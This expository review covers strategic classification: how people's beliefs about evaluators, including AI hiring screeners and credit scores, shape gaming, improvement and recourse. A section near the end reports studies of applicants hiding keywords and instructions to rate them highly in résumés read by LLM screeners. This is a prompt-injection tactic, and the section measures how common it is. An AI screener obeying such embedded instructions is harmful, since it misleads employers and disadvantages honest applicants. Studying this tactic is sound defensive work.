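The paper's numerical example uses about 20,000 simulated people with two features each, and a firm that doesn't adjust its rule for gaming. In both cases, the unqualified people were centred on (20, 30). When the qualified people were centred on (20, 40), the firm did worse against biased people than against rational ones. When they were centred on (30, 50), it did better. The likely reason is that most qualified people in the second case were already above the threshold, so most of the people whose attempts to cross it failed were unqualified.

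A firm that knows about the bias can choose a rule that allows for it, and will do at least as well as a firm that doesn't know. But it may still do worse than it would against skilled gamers, as it did in the third simulation. This may be because, as in the worked example, an applicant who makes the effort passes only if her résumé is at least as good as her letter, whatever cutoff the employer announces. If the employer lowered the cutoff to 64, the applicant at (60, 80) would get in without doing anything, but someone who starts at (60, 50), with a true score of 58, would add 9 points to each document and get in too.

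Once the firm adjusts its rule, mistaken beliefs aren't always bad for the people who hold them. In the third simulation, people were better off overall when they were biased, because the firm's new rule accepted some of them without any effort on their part.

### How common are these errors?

If people knew the rule and gamed it precisely, their scores would cluster at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. In the worked example, applicants would cluster at exactly 60. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in published data and mostly didn't find it. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Restaurants' average ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's high school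 exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but these came from teachers, who knew the marks and could raise a student's score to a pass. The jumps disappeared after the state changed its grading procedures in 2012.

The credit data are weaker evidence than the exams because lenders use several cutoffs and consider other information. There is also an explanation that doesn't involve beliefs, since even a student who knows the pass mark can't control her exact score.

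Jagadeesan and colleagues model imperfect gaming by having each person respond to the true weights plus an individual random error, and these errors average zero across people. Some people undershoot the cutoff and others overshoot it, so fewer bunch right at it. In a one-feature version, an evaluator that expects these noisy responses sets a less strict cutoff than one that expects perfect gaming. This lowers the social burden, which is the average effort qualified people need to be accepted.

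Folk theories are different because people share them. If a thousand applicants have read the same advice, their errors won't average out to zero. Their true scores wouldn't cluster at the cutoff either, so we can't tell from the lack of a cluster whether people's errors are random or shared. We might be able to tell from the features themselves. Applicants who all believed in equal weights would cluster along the line where the average of the résumé and letter scores is 60. An employer with the raw data could look for such a line to learn what its applicants believe.

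*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds other psychological biases and distinguishes two ways an evaluator can fail. An evaluator over-defends when it sets a high bar against gaming that never happens, as the employer with the cutoff of 73 did, and under-defends when people change more than it expected. The argument that mistakes only keep people out does not hold in the paper's model, because people can overestimate their chances or fear rejection so much that they spend more than the outcome is worth.

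One of their biases is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. By default, they weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If our applicants felt the cost of effort that way, they would accept a cost of at most 111 instead of 250, so they would close a gap of at most 8.7 points instead of 13, even if they knew the rule exactly. With the cutoff at 73, good applicants who started between 60 and about 64 would give up.

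Lv and colleagues then trained classifiers on the assumption that people are rational and tested them on simulated people who were not. On each of six datasets, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points lower than against rational people. These figures show how much the assumption could matter if people behave as simulated. Lv and colleagues took the simulated behaviour from behavioural economics and did not observe any applicants.

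### What the model leaves out

The response formula works for any set of perceived weights, but Prelec's function limits which sets can occur. A feature's perceived weight is zero if its true weight is zero and positive if its true weight is positive, so a person can misjudge how much a feature matters but not whether it matters.

Credit scoring is a useful case because the company behind the score knows the rule. In a survey for FICO's *The Informed Borrower Opportunity*, 72% of Americans either wrongly believed that carrying a small credit card balance helps their score or weren't sure, and 67% either wrongly believed that income counts directly or weren't sure. Because these figures include people who weren't sure, the share who hold each belief is smaller. Someone who acts on the first belief pays interest every month without raising her score, and if the balance grows large, it will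 lower her score.

An invented feature can also be impossible to change. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) found that 41% of Americans thought age counted in a credit score and 38% thought marital status did. A young borrower who believes her age counts against her can't change it, but the belief makes the threshold look further away, so she may give up like the applicant at (65, 30). Applicants are also likely to overlook some features, such as which AI model wrote a cover letter.

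The authors also assume that people know the threshold. Someone who knows the weights perfectly but thinks the cutoff is 55 will stop at 55 and fail if the real cutoff is higher. This is probably the most important simplification for job applicants, because they seldom know the cutoff and much of the damage in the worked example came from misjudging the distance.

The model also assumes that each person is certain of her belief. Someone who weighs several possible rules, as people do in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, might aim slightly above her best guess to be safe. In the model, effort on one feature changes only that feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) allows work on one feature to change others, as when a course improves both a person's résumé and what she can write in a letter. She may then make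 useful progress on a feature she has forgotten about.

Finally, the people in the model act once and never learn, but a real applicant at (50, 60) may apply again after her rejection. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? (2025)*, people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted sum of past ones, so their beliefs lag behind the evaluator's changes. That still requires seeing the old rules, whereas a rejected applicant sees only that 55 and 65 were not enough. This could mean that the résumé counts for more than she thought, that the letter does, or that the cutoff is higher than 60. If she concludes that she should have worked harder on both documents, she will get in next time and still believe that they count equally.

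## Do people change their behaviour to suit what they think an AI wants?

The theory predicts how a person will respond, given her belief about the evaluator. The largest set of experiments testing this on real people concerns one folk theory, that AI cares more about analytical ability than about intuition or feeling. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. The size of the change varied a good deal across measures.

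### Real applicants

Before the experiments, the researchers surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, a recruitment software company. Equalture had not told the applicants who or what would assess them. Their guesses averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), leaning towards an algorithm. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. Suspicion therefore accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in how much people said they had adjusted.

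The researchers then advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a platform for freelancers, stating in one advertisement that an AI would assess applications and in the other that a human would. Applicants had to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 valid applications averaged 4.41 for the AI job and 4.02 for the human one, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

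This pilot is weak evidence that the AI caused the difference. The researchers couldn't assign people at random on Upwork, so they invited freelancers in batches that alternated between the two jobs. Only 354 of the 1,861 people invited applied. The mention of AI may have discouraged some intuitive people from applying without changing anyone's answers.

### Controlled experiments

Study 1 asked 513 participants to imagine applying to a fictitious college and told them, at random, that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers deliberately gave no details of the task. On a seven-point scale, people who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than people who expected a human assessor. Both effects were about 0.44 standard deviations.

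Participants also rated how far their assessor would favour analytical qualities over intuitive ones, giving the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19. Goergen and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation test, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Expecting an AI raised the belief rating by 1.61 points. With the assessor held constant, participants described themselves as 0.18 points more analytical for each extra point of belief. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3 of the total 0.41-point difference in self-descriptions, so the belief appears to account for most of it.

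The multiplication is less reliable than it looks. Participants were randomly assigned to face the AI, so the AI did change the belief. But the beliefs themselves were not randomly assigned, and someone who is proud of her logical mind may both describe herself as analytical and assume that an AI will value logic, without the assumption causing the description.

The effect appeared again in four similar experiments, at between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations. It also appeared in Study 2, at 0.30 standard deviations, among 1,166 people from a sample chosen to match the US population. The researchers had first measured these people's knowledge of AI, their attitudes to it and how often they used it. None of these reliably changed the effect, so familiarity with AI does not seem to prevent it. The effect was stronger, however, among younger people.

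Study 3 added a group who were asked to describe how they approach tasks, with no mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. So people exaggerated slightly for a human and more for an AI. At least four days later, 1,138 participants came back and described themselves again, some for a different assessor. Those who faced both kinds of assessor averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. Their way of thinking is unlikely to have changed in the meantime, so this looks like gaming, although a self-description is only a rough guide to what someone is really like.

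Goergen and colleagues illustrated what such a shift could do to hiring by imagining an employer that wants people who score above 6. In this example, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them, and other thresholds gave similar patterns. This figure overstates the AI's effect, because people's answers also vary from week to week with the same assessor, so some of the 27% would have crossed the threshold anyway. We would also need to know how many people would pass only with a human assessor. And if everybody exaggerated by the same amount, an employer that took the ten highest scorers would hire the same ten people.

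### A choice with something at stake

In Study 4, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They could not give themselves a high mark for everything, as they could with ratings, because moving one attribute up meant moving another down. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the ranking would decide whether they got into a paid research pool, and that either a "qualified algorithm" or a "qualified person" would assess it.

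The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (all four ranked first) and 26 (all four ranked last). The median total was 16 for people facing the algorithm and 18 for people facing the person. The effect did not depend on what participants thought the position required.

Three more studies used the same task, each with a third group. In the table, a lower median means a more analytical ranking, and $r$ is the size of the difference between the AI and human groups.

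| Study | People | Human | AI | Third group | $r$, AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,789 | 18 | 16 | None | 0.11 |
| 5a | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI; considered that they might be wrong about it) | 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI; read that it may value intuition) | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, then a human decides) | 0.15 |

These effects are small. An $r$ of 0.11 means that if we picked one person at random from each group in Study 4, the one facing the algorithm would have the more analytical ranking about 56% of the time, where 50% means no effect. For the self-ratings in Study 1, the equivalent figure is 62%. With thousands of participants, even a small difference can be statistically reliable.

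Some employers tell applicants that AI handles the early rounds but a person makes the final decision. In Study 6, applicants in that position fell between those assessed only by AI and those assessed only by a person, so promising a human decision reduced the effect of AI assessment but didn't remove it.

### Changing the belief

Studies 5a and 5b are the most important of the twelve because they help separate the effect of beliefs about an AI assessor from other reasons people might describe themselves differently to it, such as feeling less embarrassed or caring less about a machine's opinion. Some of the people facing the same algorithm first did an exercise meant to change what they believed about it. In the terms of strategic classification, the researchers kept the decision rule $f$ the same and changed the perceived rule $\hat{f}$.

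In Study 5a, one group facing the algorithm was asked to consider that their expectations of it might be wrong and to write down why. The instructions didn't specify those expectations. This group ranked the analytical attributes no higher than people who faced a human did. The difference between the two groups facing the algorithm had an effect size of $r = 0.13$.

In Study 5b, participants read that some people mistakenly think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and were asked to write down why an algorithm might focus on such things. They then ranked the analytical attributes slightly lower than people facing a human evaluator did, so the effect reversed.

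This is good evidence that beliefs change how people present themselves, but the exercises may not have worked only by changing beliefs. Goergen and colleagues tested the exercises beforehand on separate groups. The one in 5a lowered the belief rating from 5.55 to 5.19, about halfway to the 4.90 that people gave a human, yet it removed the whole difference in the rankings. It may therefore have worked partly in another way, such as by making people think harder about who they really were. The text in 5b came close to telling people what to emphasise, and some may have done so to please the researchers without believing the text. Those who did believe it acted as the best-response formula predicts, since their perceived rule now gave intuition more weight.

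### Interviews

Interview studies have found that AI assessment changes how honestly people present themselves, but not always in the same direction. Suen and Hung's *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025) studied 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers. When an AI helped with the assessment, applicants did less of what psychologists call extensive image creation, such as inventing accomplishments or borrowing other people's experiences. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), a field study of real applicants by the same researchers, compared three designs of AI interview and found that some led applicants to exaggerate more and others less.

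*From Opacity to Transparency*, which Suen co-wrote with Lakhiwal, Liu and others, points the other way. In one experiment, 466 people recorded answers to interview questions for a managerial job. Those who knew only that an AI would evaluate them reported more invention than those expecting a human, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and less honest self-promotion by the same amount. The pattern was similar when the researchers interviewed 398 people for 100 places on a real task that paid $50. Independent raters who compared each interview with the applicant's earlier writing sample also noticed more embellishment in the AI group. Most people invented little, with an average of 1.5 out of 7 across all 398. When applicants got an explanation of how the AI would judge them, the difference largely disappeared.

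One possible reason for the disagreement is that the AI assisted a human assessor in Suen and Hung's 144 interviews, while in the later experiments it was the only evaluator applicants knew about. Another is that applicants have beliefs about whether software can detect a lie, which the folk theory about analytical ability doesn't cover. Applicants who think the software will catch them lying have a reason to be careful.

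In the later experiments, applicants don't seem to have had a clear rule in mind. Lakhiwal told the University of Georgia, for its article *Interviewing with AI?*, that applicants were "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation" to meet the evaluator's criteria. When asked whether embellishing was ethical, applicants said it was necessary in such an unpredictable setting.

### Does it help?

Goergen and colleagues measured how people presented themselves, but not whether it helped them. Their experiments also don't show that people are wrong to believe AI favours analytical applicants. Some hiring systems may well do so, although the researchers point out that AI is getting better at reading emotion.

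The belief that AI evaluators favour logical applicants looks wrong for at least one commercial system. The interview platform that Lakhiwal and colleagues used calculated an "affinity" score for each applicant from their facial expressions. The score was supposed to measure traits such as politeness, compassion and cooperation, so an applicant who prepared to seem logical would have prepared to show the wrong trait.

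Whether embellishment helped applicants in these interviews depended on who was judging. In the first experiment, applicants who knew only that an AI would evaluate them averaged 61.4 out of 100 for affinity, compared with 56.8 for those expecting a human. The AI score did not separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. But human raters in the study with the real job marked the AI group 0.41 standard deviations lower than the group expecting a human. An applicant who embellishes for the software may therefore be marked down when a recruiter watches the recording.

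The clearest sign that people can misjudge what an AI wants comes from a study of online work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images. Everybody knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. The highest-scoring 30% of captions for each image earned a $1 bonus. Half the participants expected ChatGPT to grade the captions, and half expected a graduate student.

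The people writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than those writing for a human, 251 characters on average against 229, but spent less time on each. They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, against 10%, which suggests that more of them were getting help from other tools. Almog and colleagues suspect that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer that. If so, they were mistaken, since an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point out of nine from the human graders but only half a point from ChatGPT.

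ChatGPT also graded all the captions, giving an average of 6.05 to those people wrote for it and 6.32 to those they wrote for a person. The captions written for ChatGPT were longer, which should have raised their average by about 0.1 points, so something else about them lowered it by more than that.

This doesn't show whether a participant would have earned more by writing differently, because people competed for bonuses only under their own type of evaluator. The researchers also didn't measure what participants believed about ChatGPT's preferences. People may simply have tried less hard for a machine. Participants writing for a human said they would be happier about a high score, apart from the money, than those writing for ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). In Study 3, people facing an AI said they would put less effort into tasks.

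### Who applies at all

People can also respond to an evaluator they dislike by choosing not to be evaluated. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) had 1,191 people in the UK write a short application based on their performance in an arithmetic task. Each person then decided whether to apply under four arrangements. In two, either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the applications alone. In the other two, one of them gave the final score after seeing the other's. Applicants received £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while those who didn't apply received a guaranteed £4. A risk-neutral person would therefore expect to earn more by applying only if their chance of ranking first was above one in four.

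When GPT-4o replaced the human, the share of men who applied fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 33.1% to 30.0%, and the share of women fell by 4.6 points, from 33.4% to 28.8%. The sample is too small to establish that the fall differed between men and women. When the human had the final say and GPT-4o only advised, the fall was small and could have been chance. When GPT-4o had the final say, the share of women who applied was still down 3.6 points.

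Most people who dropped out had also avoided competition in an earlier round, when they could choose between piece-rate pay and competing for a higher rate. Only 19% of the women who had avoided competition applied when GPT-4o was the sole judge, yet GPT-4o gave this group's applications the highest marks of any group. Many of them misjudged their chances and lost an opportunity, like the applicant in the worked example who gave up two points short of the threshold.

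Low expectations of success don't explain the whole fall, though. People who expected higher scores were more likely to apply, but the fall under GPT-4o stayed the same after Irlenbusch and colleagues controlled for expected scores and attitudes to AI. They asked about both only after people had decided whether to apply, so the answers may partly be justifications of that decision.

Beliefs about AI evaluators can also affect who applies for a job. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe a field study of technology-sector hiring by Avery and colleagues (2024), in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Many of the women believed that an AI would be less prejudiced than a human. Applicants' scores may therefore change after an employer announces AI screening because different people apply, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

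### Hidden text in résumés

Outside experiments, the most measurable sign of people gaming an evaluator they can't see is the hidden text some applicants put in their résumés. The type of text shows how they think the evaluator works. Some hide keywords, which makes sense if the software counts matching terms. Others hide instructions to rate the candidate highly, which makes sense only if a language model reads the résumé and follows instructions in it. Fortune noted in 2024 that the keyword version had been around for years before AI screening revived it.

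Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 200,000 real résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ. The text they found included lists of skills, a copy of the job's requirements and a professional certification. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden text and that the rate rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Some of these applicants may not have known about the text, because it was already in a template they had used.

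Other counts are similar or somewhat higher. The Independent reported that the hiring platform Greenhouse puts the figure at 1% of applications. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés that one of its AI systems scans, and estimates a single-digit percentage overall.

The figure is much higher when researchers ask job seekers. In a survey of 1,200 Americans for Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*, 41% said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. The two Greenhouse figures don't necessarily conflict, since one counts people who have ever used hidden text and the other counts applications, and someone who sends out 100 applications may have used it in only a few. Detection also misses some cases, and some respondents may have had ordinary keywords in mind. Counts of actual résumés are the better guide to how much gaming an employer will face.

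Nobody has good evidence on how often hidden text in résumés works. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test it on real hiring decisions, for ethical reasons. One of them, Neil Gong, thinks it would have been completely effective a few years ago, before AI developers knew about it. Fortune reported a ManpowerGroup executive as saying that hidden keywords do work but might explain only 10% to 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

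Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old applicant in The New York Times' *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), learned from TikTok to hide text in his résumé. He reasoned that no human would review the résumé and that he only needed a first chance. He didn't get the job, although one rejection is little evidence of whether the method works. He would have been wrong about human review at hireEZ, where a person makes the final screening decision. One recruiter told the newspaper that some managers think hidden text is a stroke of genius, while others consider it deceitful.

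## When do beliefs lead people to seek recourse instead of gaming?

Hiding text in a résumé is plainly gaming, because it can't make anyone better at the job. Closing two credit cards to get a loan approved after a refusal is harder to classify, because the lender sees the same data whether the borrower has removed a temptation to overspend or only made her record look better.

### A causal test

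Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by asking whether the change causes the quality the evaluator cares about. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants contribute more in response. If contributing teaches people to program, they become better engineers. But if skilled programmers simply like to contribute, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising her skill. The company's past data could look much the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated either way.

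To apply the test to a whole rule $f$, Miller and colleagues compare people's average quality $Y$ before and after they respond to it:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ before}\,]$$

The rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. Because $I(f)$ is an average, a rule can encourage improvement overall even if some people game it.

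*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often change a visible feature through something the evaluator can't see. An exam score, for example, can rise because a student learned the material or because she cheated. Sorting the features themselves into causal and non-causal ones can therefore mislead.

A rule that uses only a non-causal feature can also encourage improvement. Suppose an employer looks only at interview scores, which reflect skill but don't produce it. If practising the job makes it easier to interview well, the easiest way for applicants to get a high score includes some practice, and their skill rises. Miller and colleagues analyse a formal version in which quality rises by $-C_{12}$, where $C_{12}$ measures how much harder work on one feature makes work on the other. When each kind of work makes the other easier,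 $C_{12}$ is negative and people improve.

They also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, because anyone who could always design such rules could use that ability to work out the causes. Correlations alone often aren't enough to do this.

### When improvement pays

Even if a person knows which actions would improve her, she may find gaming cheaper. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse this choice with a student whose grade combines a test and homework. She can study, which raises both marks, or she can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds $s_T$ points to the test and $s_W$ to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds $c_T$ to the test and an hour of copying adds $c_W$ to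 the homework. The teacher can find weights that make studying the best use of all her time exactly when

$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1$$

The left side is the number of hours of cheating and copying needed to replace one hour of studying. If it is below one, dishonesty is quicker whatever the weights. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to one mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other. Replacing an hour of studying takes an hour and twenty minutes of cheating and copying, so studying can be the better choice even though it raises each mark more slowly than the dishonest method does.

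Studying raises a student's grade more than cheating does only if the weights are balanced, so her choice depends on what she believes the weights are. Suppose the test and the homework each count for half. An hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of cheating on the test adds 1.5. A student who wrongly believes that the test counts for 80% thinks that cheating adds 2.4. If she spends six hours cheating, she gains 9 points instead of the 12 she would have gained by studying. The opposite mistake does some good, since a student who believes in equal weights will study even if the test really counts for 80%. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that students know the weights, so their result describes what a teacher can achieve by announcing a grading scheme that students understand and believe.

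How close people think they are to the threshold also affects the choice. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people choose between manipulation, improvement and doing nothing. Manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score by more and makes the person qualified. Because neither has a certain result, people weigh how much each would increase their chance of acceptance against the effort it takes.

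In this invented example, acceptance is again worth 250 to the applicant. Polishing her application costs 25 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Taking a course costs 100 and adds between 5 and 20 points.

| Points short of the cutoff | Expected gain from polishing | Expected gain from the course | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 | 150 | Polish |
| 8 | 25 | 100 | Take the course |
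| 16 | −25 | −33 | Do nothing |

With these numbers, applicants less than 3 points short polish their applications, those between 3 and 14 points short take the course, and the rest give up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that everyone knows the cutoff. If applicants can misjudge it, someone who is 8 points short but thinks she is 2 short will polish her application, with a one-in-five chance of success. Someone who is 2 points short but thinks she is 8 short will take the course. So optimism can lead to gaming, and mild pessimism to improvement. Too much pessimism makes people give up, so an applicant who is 8 points short but thinks she is 16 short does nothing, though the course would probably have got her in.

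Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that an employer that expects these responses sets a stricter threshold than one that ignores strategic behaviour, which moves many unqualified people from manipulation to improvement. If the cutoff in the example rises by 3 points, the applicant who was 2 points short is now 5 short, so she takes the course. But applicants who were just above the old cutoff now have to polish their applications to get in, and those who were between 11 and 14 points short give up.

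### "You would have been accepted if"

A rejected person could avoid much of this guesswork if the evaluator told her what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to her features that would have reversed the decision. The changed features are the $x'$ that minimises the cost $c(x, x')$ while satisfying $f(x') = 1$, where 1 means acceptance. A person makes the same calculation when she works out her best response, but the evaluator uses the true rule. The applicant in the worked example who scored 50 for her résumé and 60 for her letter would learn, without needing to know the weights or the cutoff, that scores of about 59.4 and 62.4 would have got her in.

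The smallest change that would have got a borrower the loan may be one she can't make, such as being ten years older. The method of Ustun and colleagues considers only changes a person can make, and either finds the easiest one or proves that none exists. On the list for their made-up borrower, she can close two credit cards, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

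Ustun and colleagues used the method to check credit models trained on data from 30,000 people. Making the models simpler barely changed their error rate, but it left some people with no recourse and nearly doubled the change that the typical person needed to make. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which no borrower can undo. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults, so that people can recover.

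The causal test gives different results for the items on the made-up borrower's list. Paying off debt probably makes her a better risk, but opening two accounts and leaving them empty probably doesn't. Since the list gives only the feature values she needs, she could meet it by gaming or by improvement.

### How the advice can fail

Advice can hurt people if following it reverses a decision without improving what the decision is meant to assess. Ustun and colleagues describe a borrower who makes the recommended changes and gets the loan, then defaults because her ability to repay is no better. A recommended change can even be for the worse, because models learn from correlations. One of their own credit models produced a list of changes for a 28-year-old that includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

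A person may also follow the list and still fail, because it shows only the features that need to change and she may alter another one without knowing that it counts. For example, closing two credit cards also removes their credit limits, so a borrower's existing debt uses up a larger share of her available credit.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose recommending the easiest action that is likely to make the person qualified. They give the example of a hospital that predicts which visitors have Covid. Someone whose cough counts against her could take cough drops, which would change the prediction but not her risk of infection. Their method recommends vaccination instead.

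The researchers used simulated people to compare methods of advising rejected applicants. Some were programmers whom an employer judged partly on their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. One method, causal recourse, accounts for how a person's features affect each other but, like counterfactual explanations, aims only at acceptance. Both methods recommended that every rejected programmer improve the profile, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). Almost nobody became qualified by following this advice. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or job experience, which takes far more effort. An applicant who wants one job soon may therefore reasonably prefer the easier advice, as long as the employer accepts people who follow it.

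An employer may not honour its advice on how to be accepted for long. König and colleagues retrained the models on the same data and found that the new versions, though about as accurate as the old, were unlikely to accept people who had followed the low-effort advice but still accepted nearly all of those who had actually improved.

Retraining becomes a bigger problem when many people have acted on the same advice. In an example from *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), an employer tells some rejected software engineers to get a master's degree and others to make regular GitHub commits. Once enough applicants use tools that generate commits automatically, commits no longer indicate skill, and a model retrained on the new data will stop using them. Applicants who made commits as advised then face a second rejection when they reapply.

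König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if anyone who would pass the original rule after following the advice would also pass the best updated rule, however many people have followed it. They proved that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, advice can fail this test only if it tells people to change a feature that is an effect of quality, such as GitHub activity, or if the evaluator used such a feature in deciding whom to reject or what to recommend.

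The second problem can undermine even good advice. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the employer accepts them. Applicants without a degree need more natural independence to be qualified, and only the qualified ones among them are active on GitHub. The employer rejects those with neither a degree nor any activity. Suppose the rejected applicants all get degrees. About 18% of them are now qualified, up from none, so the degree has helped. But they look identical to the earlier degree holders, and they lower the share of degree holders who are qualified. If they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed advice.

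In all of König and colleagues' simulations, acceptance rates for people who followed improvement-focused advice stayed the same after retraining. The other two methods, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, did badly. In a test using real data on college students' first-year grades, where people who had followed the advice made up a third of the retraining data, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for both methods. The researchers had made non-causal changes easier in these tests to bring out the difference between the methods, so the drop would be smaller where improving is as easy as gaming.

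Advice aimed at improvement requires knowing which features cause the quality being evaluated, and König and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators rarely know this. In hiring, the quality itself is unclear, since employers may disagree about what makes a good employee.

### Wrong beliefs about recourse

Most rejected people aren't told what to change and have to guess. To find a change that will both get her accepted and leave her better off, a person needs to be right about the evaluator's rule and about what causes the quality it measures. Efthymiou and colleagues allow for people who are unsure of both. The belief that carrying a small credit card balance raises a credit score is wrong on both counts, because a balance neither raises the score nor makes the borrower more likely to repay. Someone who believes that an AI recruiter rewards keywords is probably right about the rule, but if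 she also believes that adding keywords makes her a stronger candidate, she may never take a course that would.

Wrong beliefs can also lead people to seek the wrong kind of remedy. König and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, distinguish changing a decision from contesting it, which means arguing that it was wrong by legal, moral or common-sense standards. Contesting a decision requires different information from changing it, because the person needs to know how the evaluator really reached it, including any features it used that she can't change. Their example is a person refused entry to an event because the system associates her country of origin with a higher risk of Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might get her in, but it would hide her grounds for complaint.

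Without that information, people can make the mistake in either direction. A borrower who wrongly believes that marital status counts in her credit score may spend months disputing a refusal that she could have reversed by paying down a card. Another may spend months paying down debt when the problem is someone else's unpaid bill on her record. In many countries the law gives people some right to an explanation, but a short list of reasons may not tell them which remedy they need.

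### Showing borrowers their scores

A large experiment suggests that correcting one belief can be enough to change behaviour. In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student lender, began letting customers see their FICO scores, which many lenders use to decide who gets a loan. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 of these borrowers. All of them could log in to see their score and two reasons for it, such as the number of accounts with late payments. About 90%, chosen at random, also received a quarterly email saying that their score was available.

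After a year, about 21% of the emailed borrowers had looked at their score on the website, roughly 8 percentage points more than in the control group. The share with a recent payment at least 30 days late was 17.5% in the control group and 0.7 percentage points (4%) lower among emailed borrowers. The emailed borrowers' average credit score was 0.7 points higher than the control group's 676.

These averages include everyone who received the emails, and more than half never opened one. If the whole effect came from borrowers whom the emails prompted to check their scores, those borrowers' rate of late payment fell by 9 percentage points and their scores rose by 8.2 points. That may not be so, because a reminder from a lender might prompt some people to pay a bill without checking their score.

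The emails seem to have changed borrowers' beliefs about their own credit scores more than their beliefs about how scoring works. In a survey a year into the experiment, 51.5% of the control group placed their score in the correct range, and emailed borrowers were 7.1 percentage points more likely to do so. Emailed borrowers were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their score, while underestimates did not change significantly. But they were no better at identifying which actions help a credit score. Over 90% of the control group already answered correctly for all but one of the listed actions.

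Many of these borrowers therefore knew roughly what to do but thought they didn't need to do it, like the applicant in the earlier table who wrongly felt safe. Only 3,511 people answered the survey, and they had better scores than those who didn't, so other borrowers may know less about the rule. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that borrowers' better knowledge of their own scores accounts for a quarter to a half of the fall in late payments.

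The fall was largest, at 3.2 points, among borrowers in the second-lowest tenth, who started with scores between 600 and 638. The lowest tenth, who had more long-overdue debts, did not show a similar fall. They may have been too far behind for news of their score to help, as in the model where people far from the cutoff give up.

Paying on time clearly counts as improvement, since lenders want to predict repayment. But Homonoff and colleagues could see only credit records, so they can't rule out that some borrowers protected their scores at the expense of their savings. The effect on late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant at two years, though the gain in scores largely remained.

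### Applying elsewhere

A rejected job applicant can also apply to a different employer without changing anything about herself. This counts as recourse only if that employer judges her afresh.

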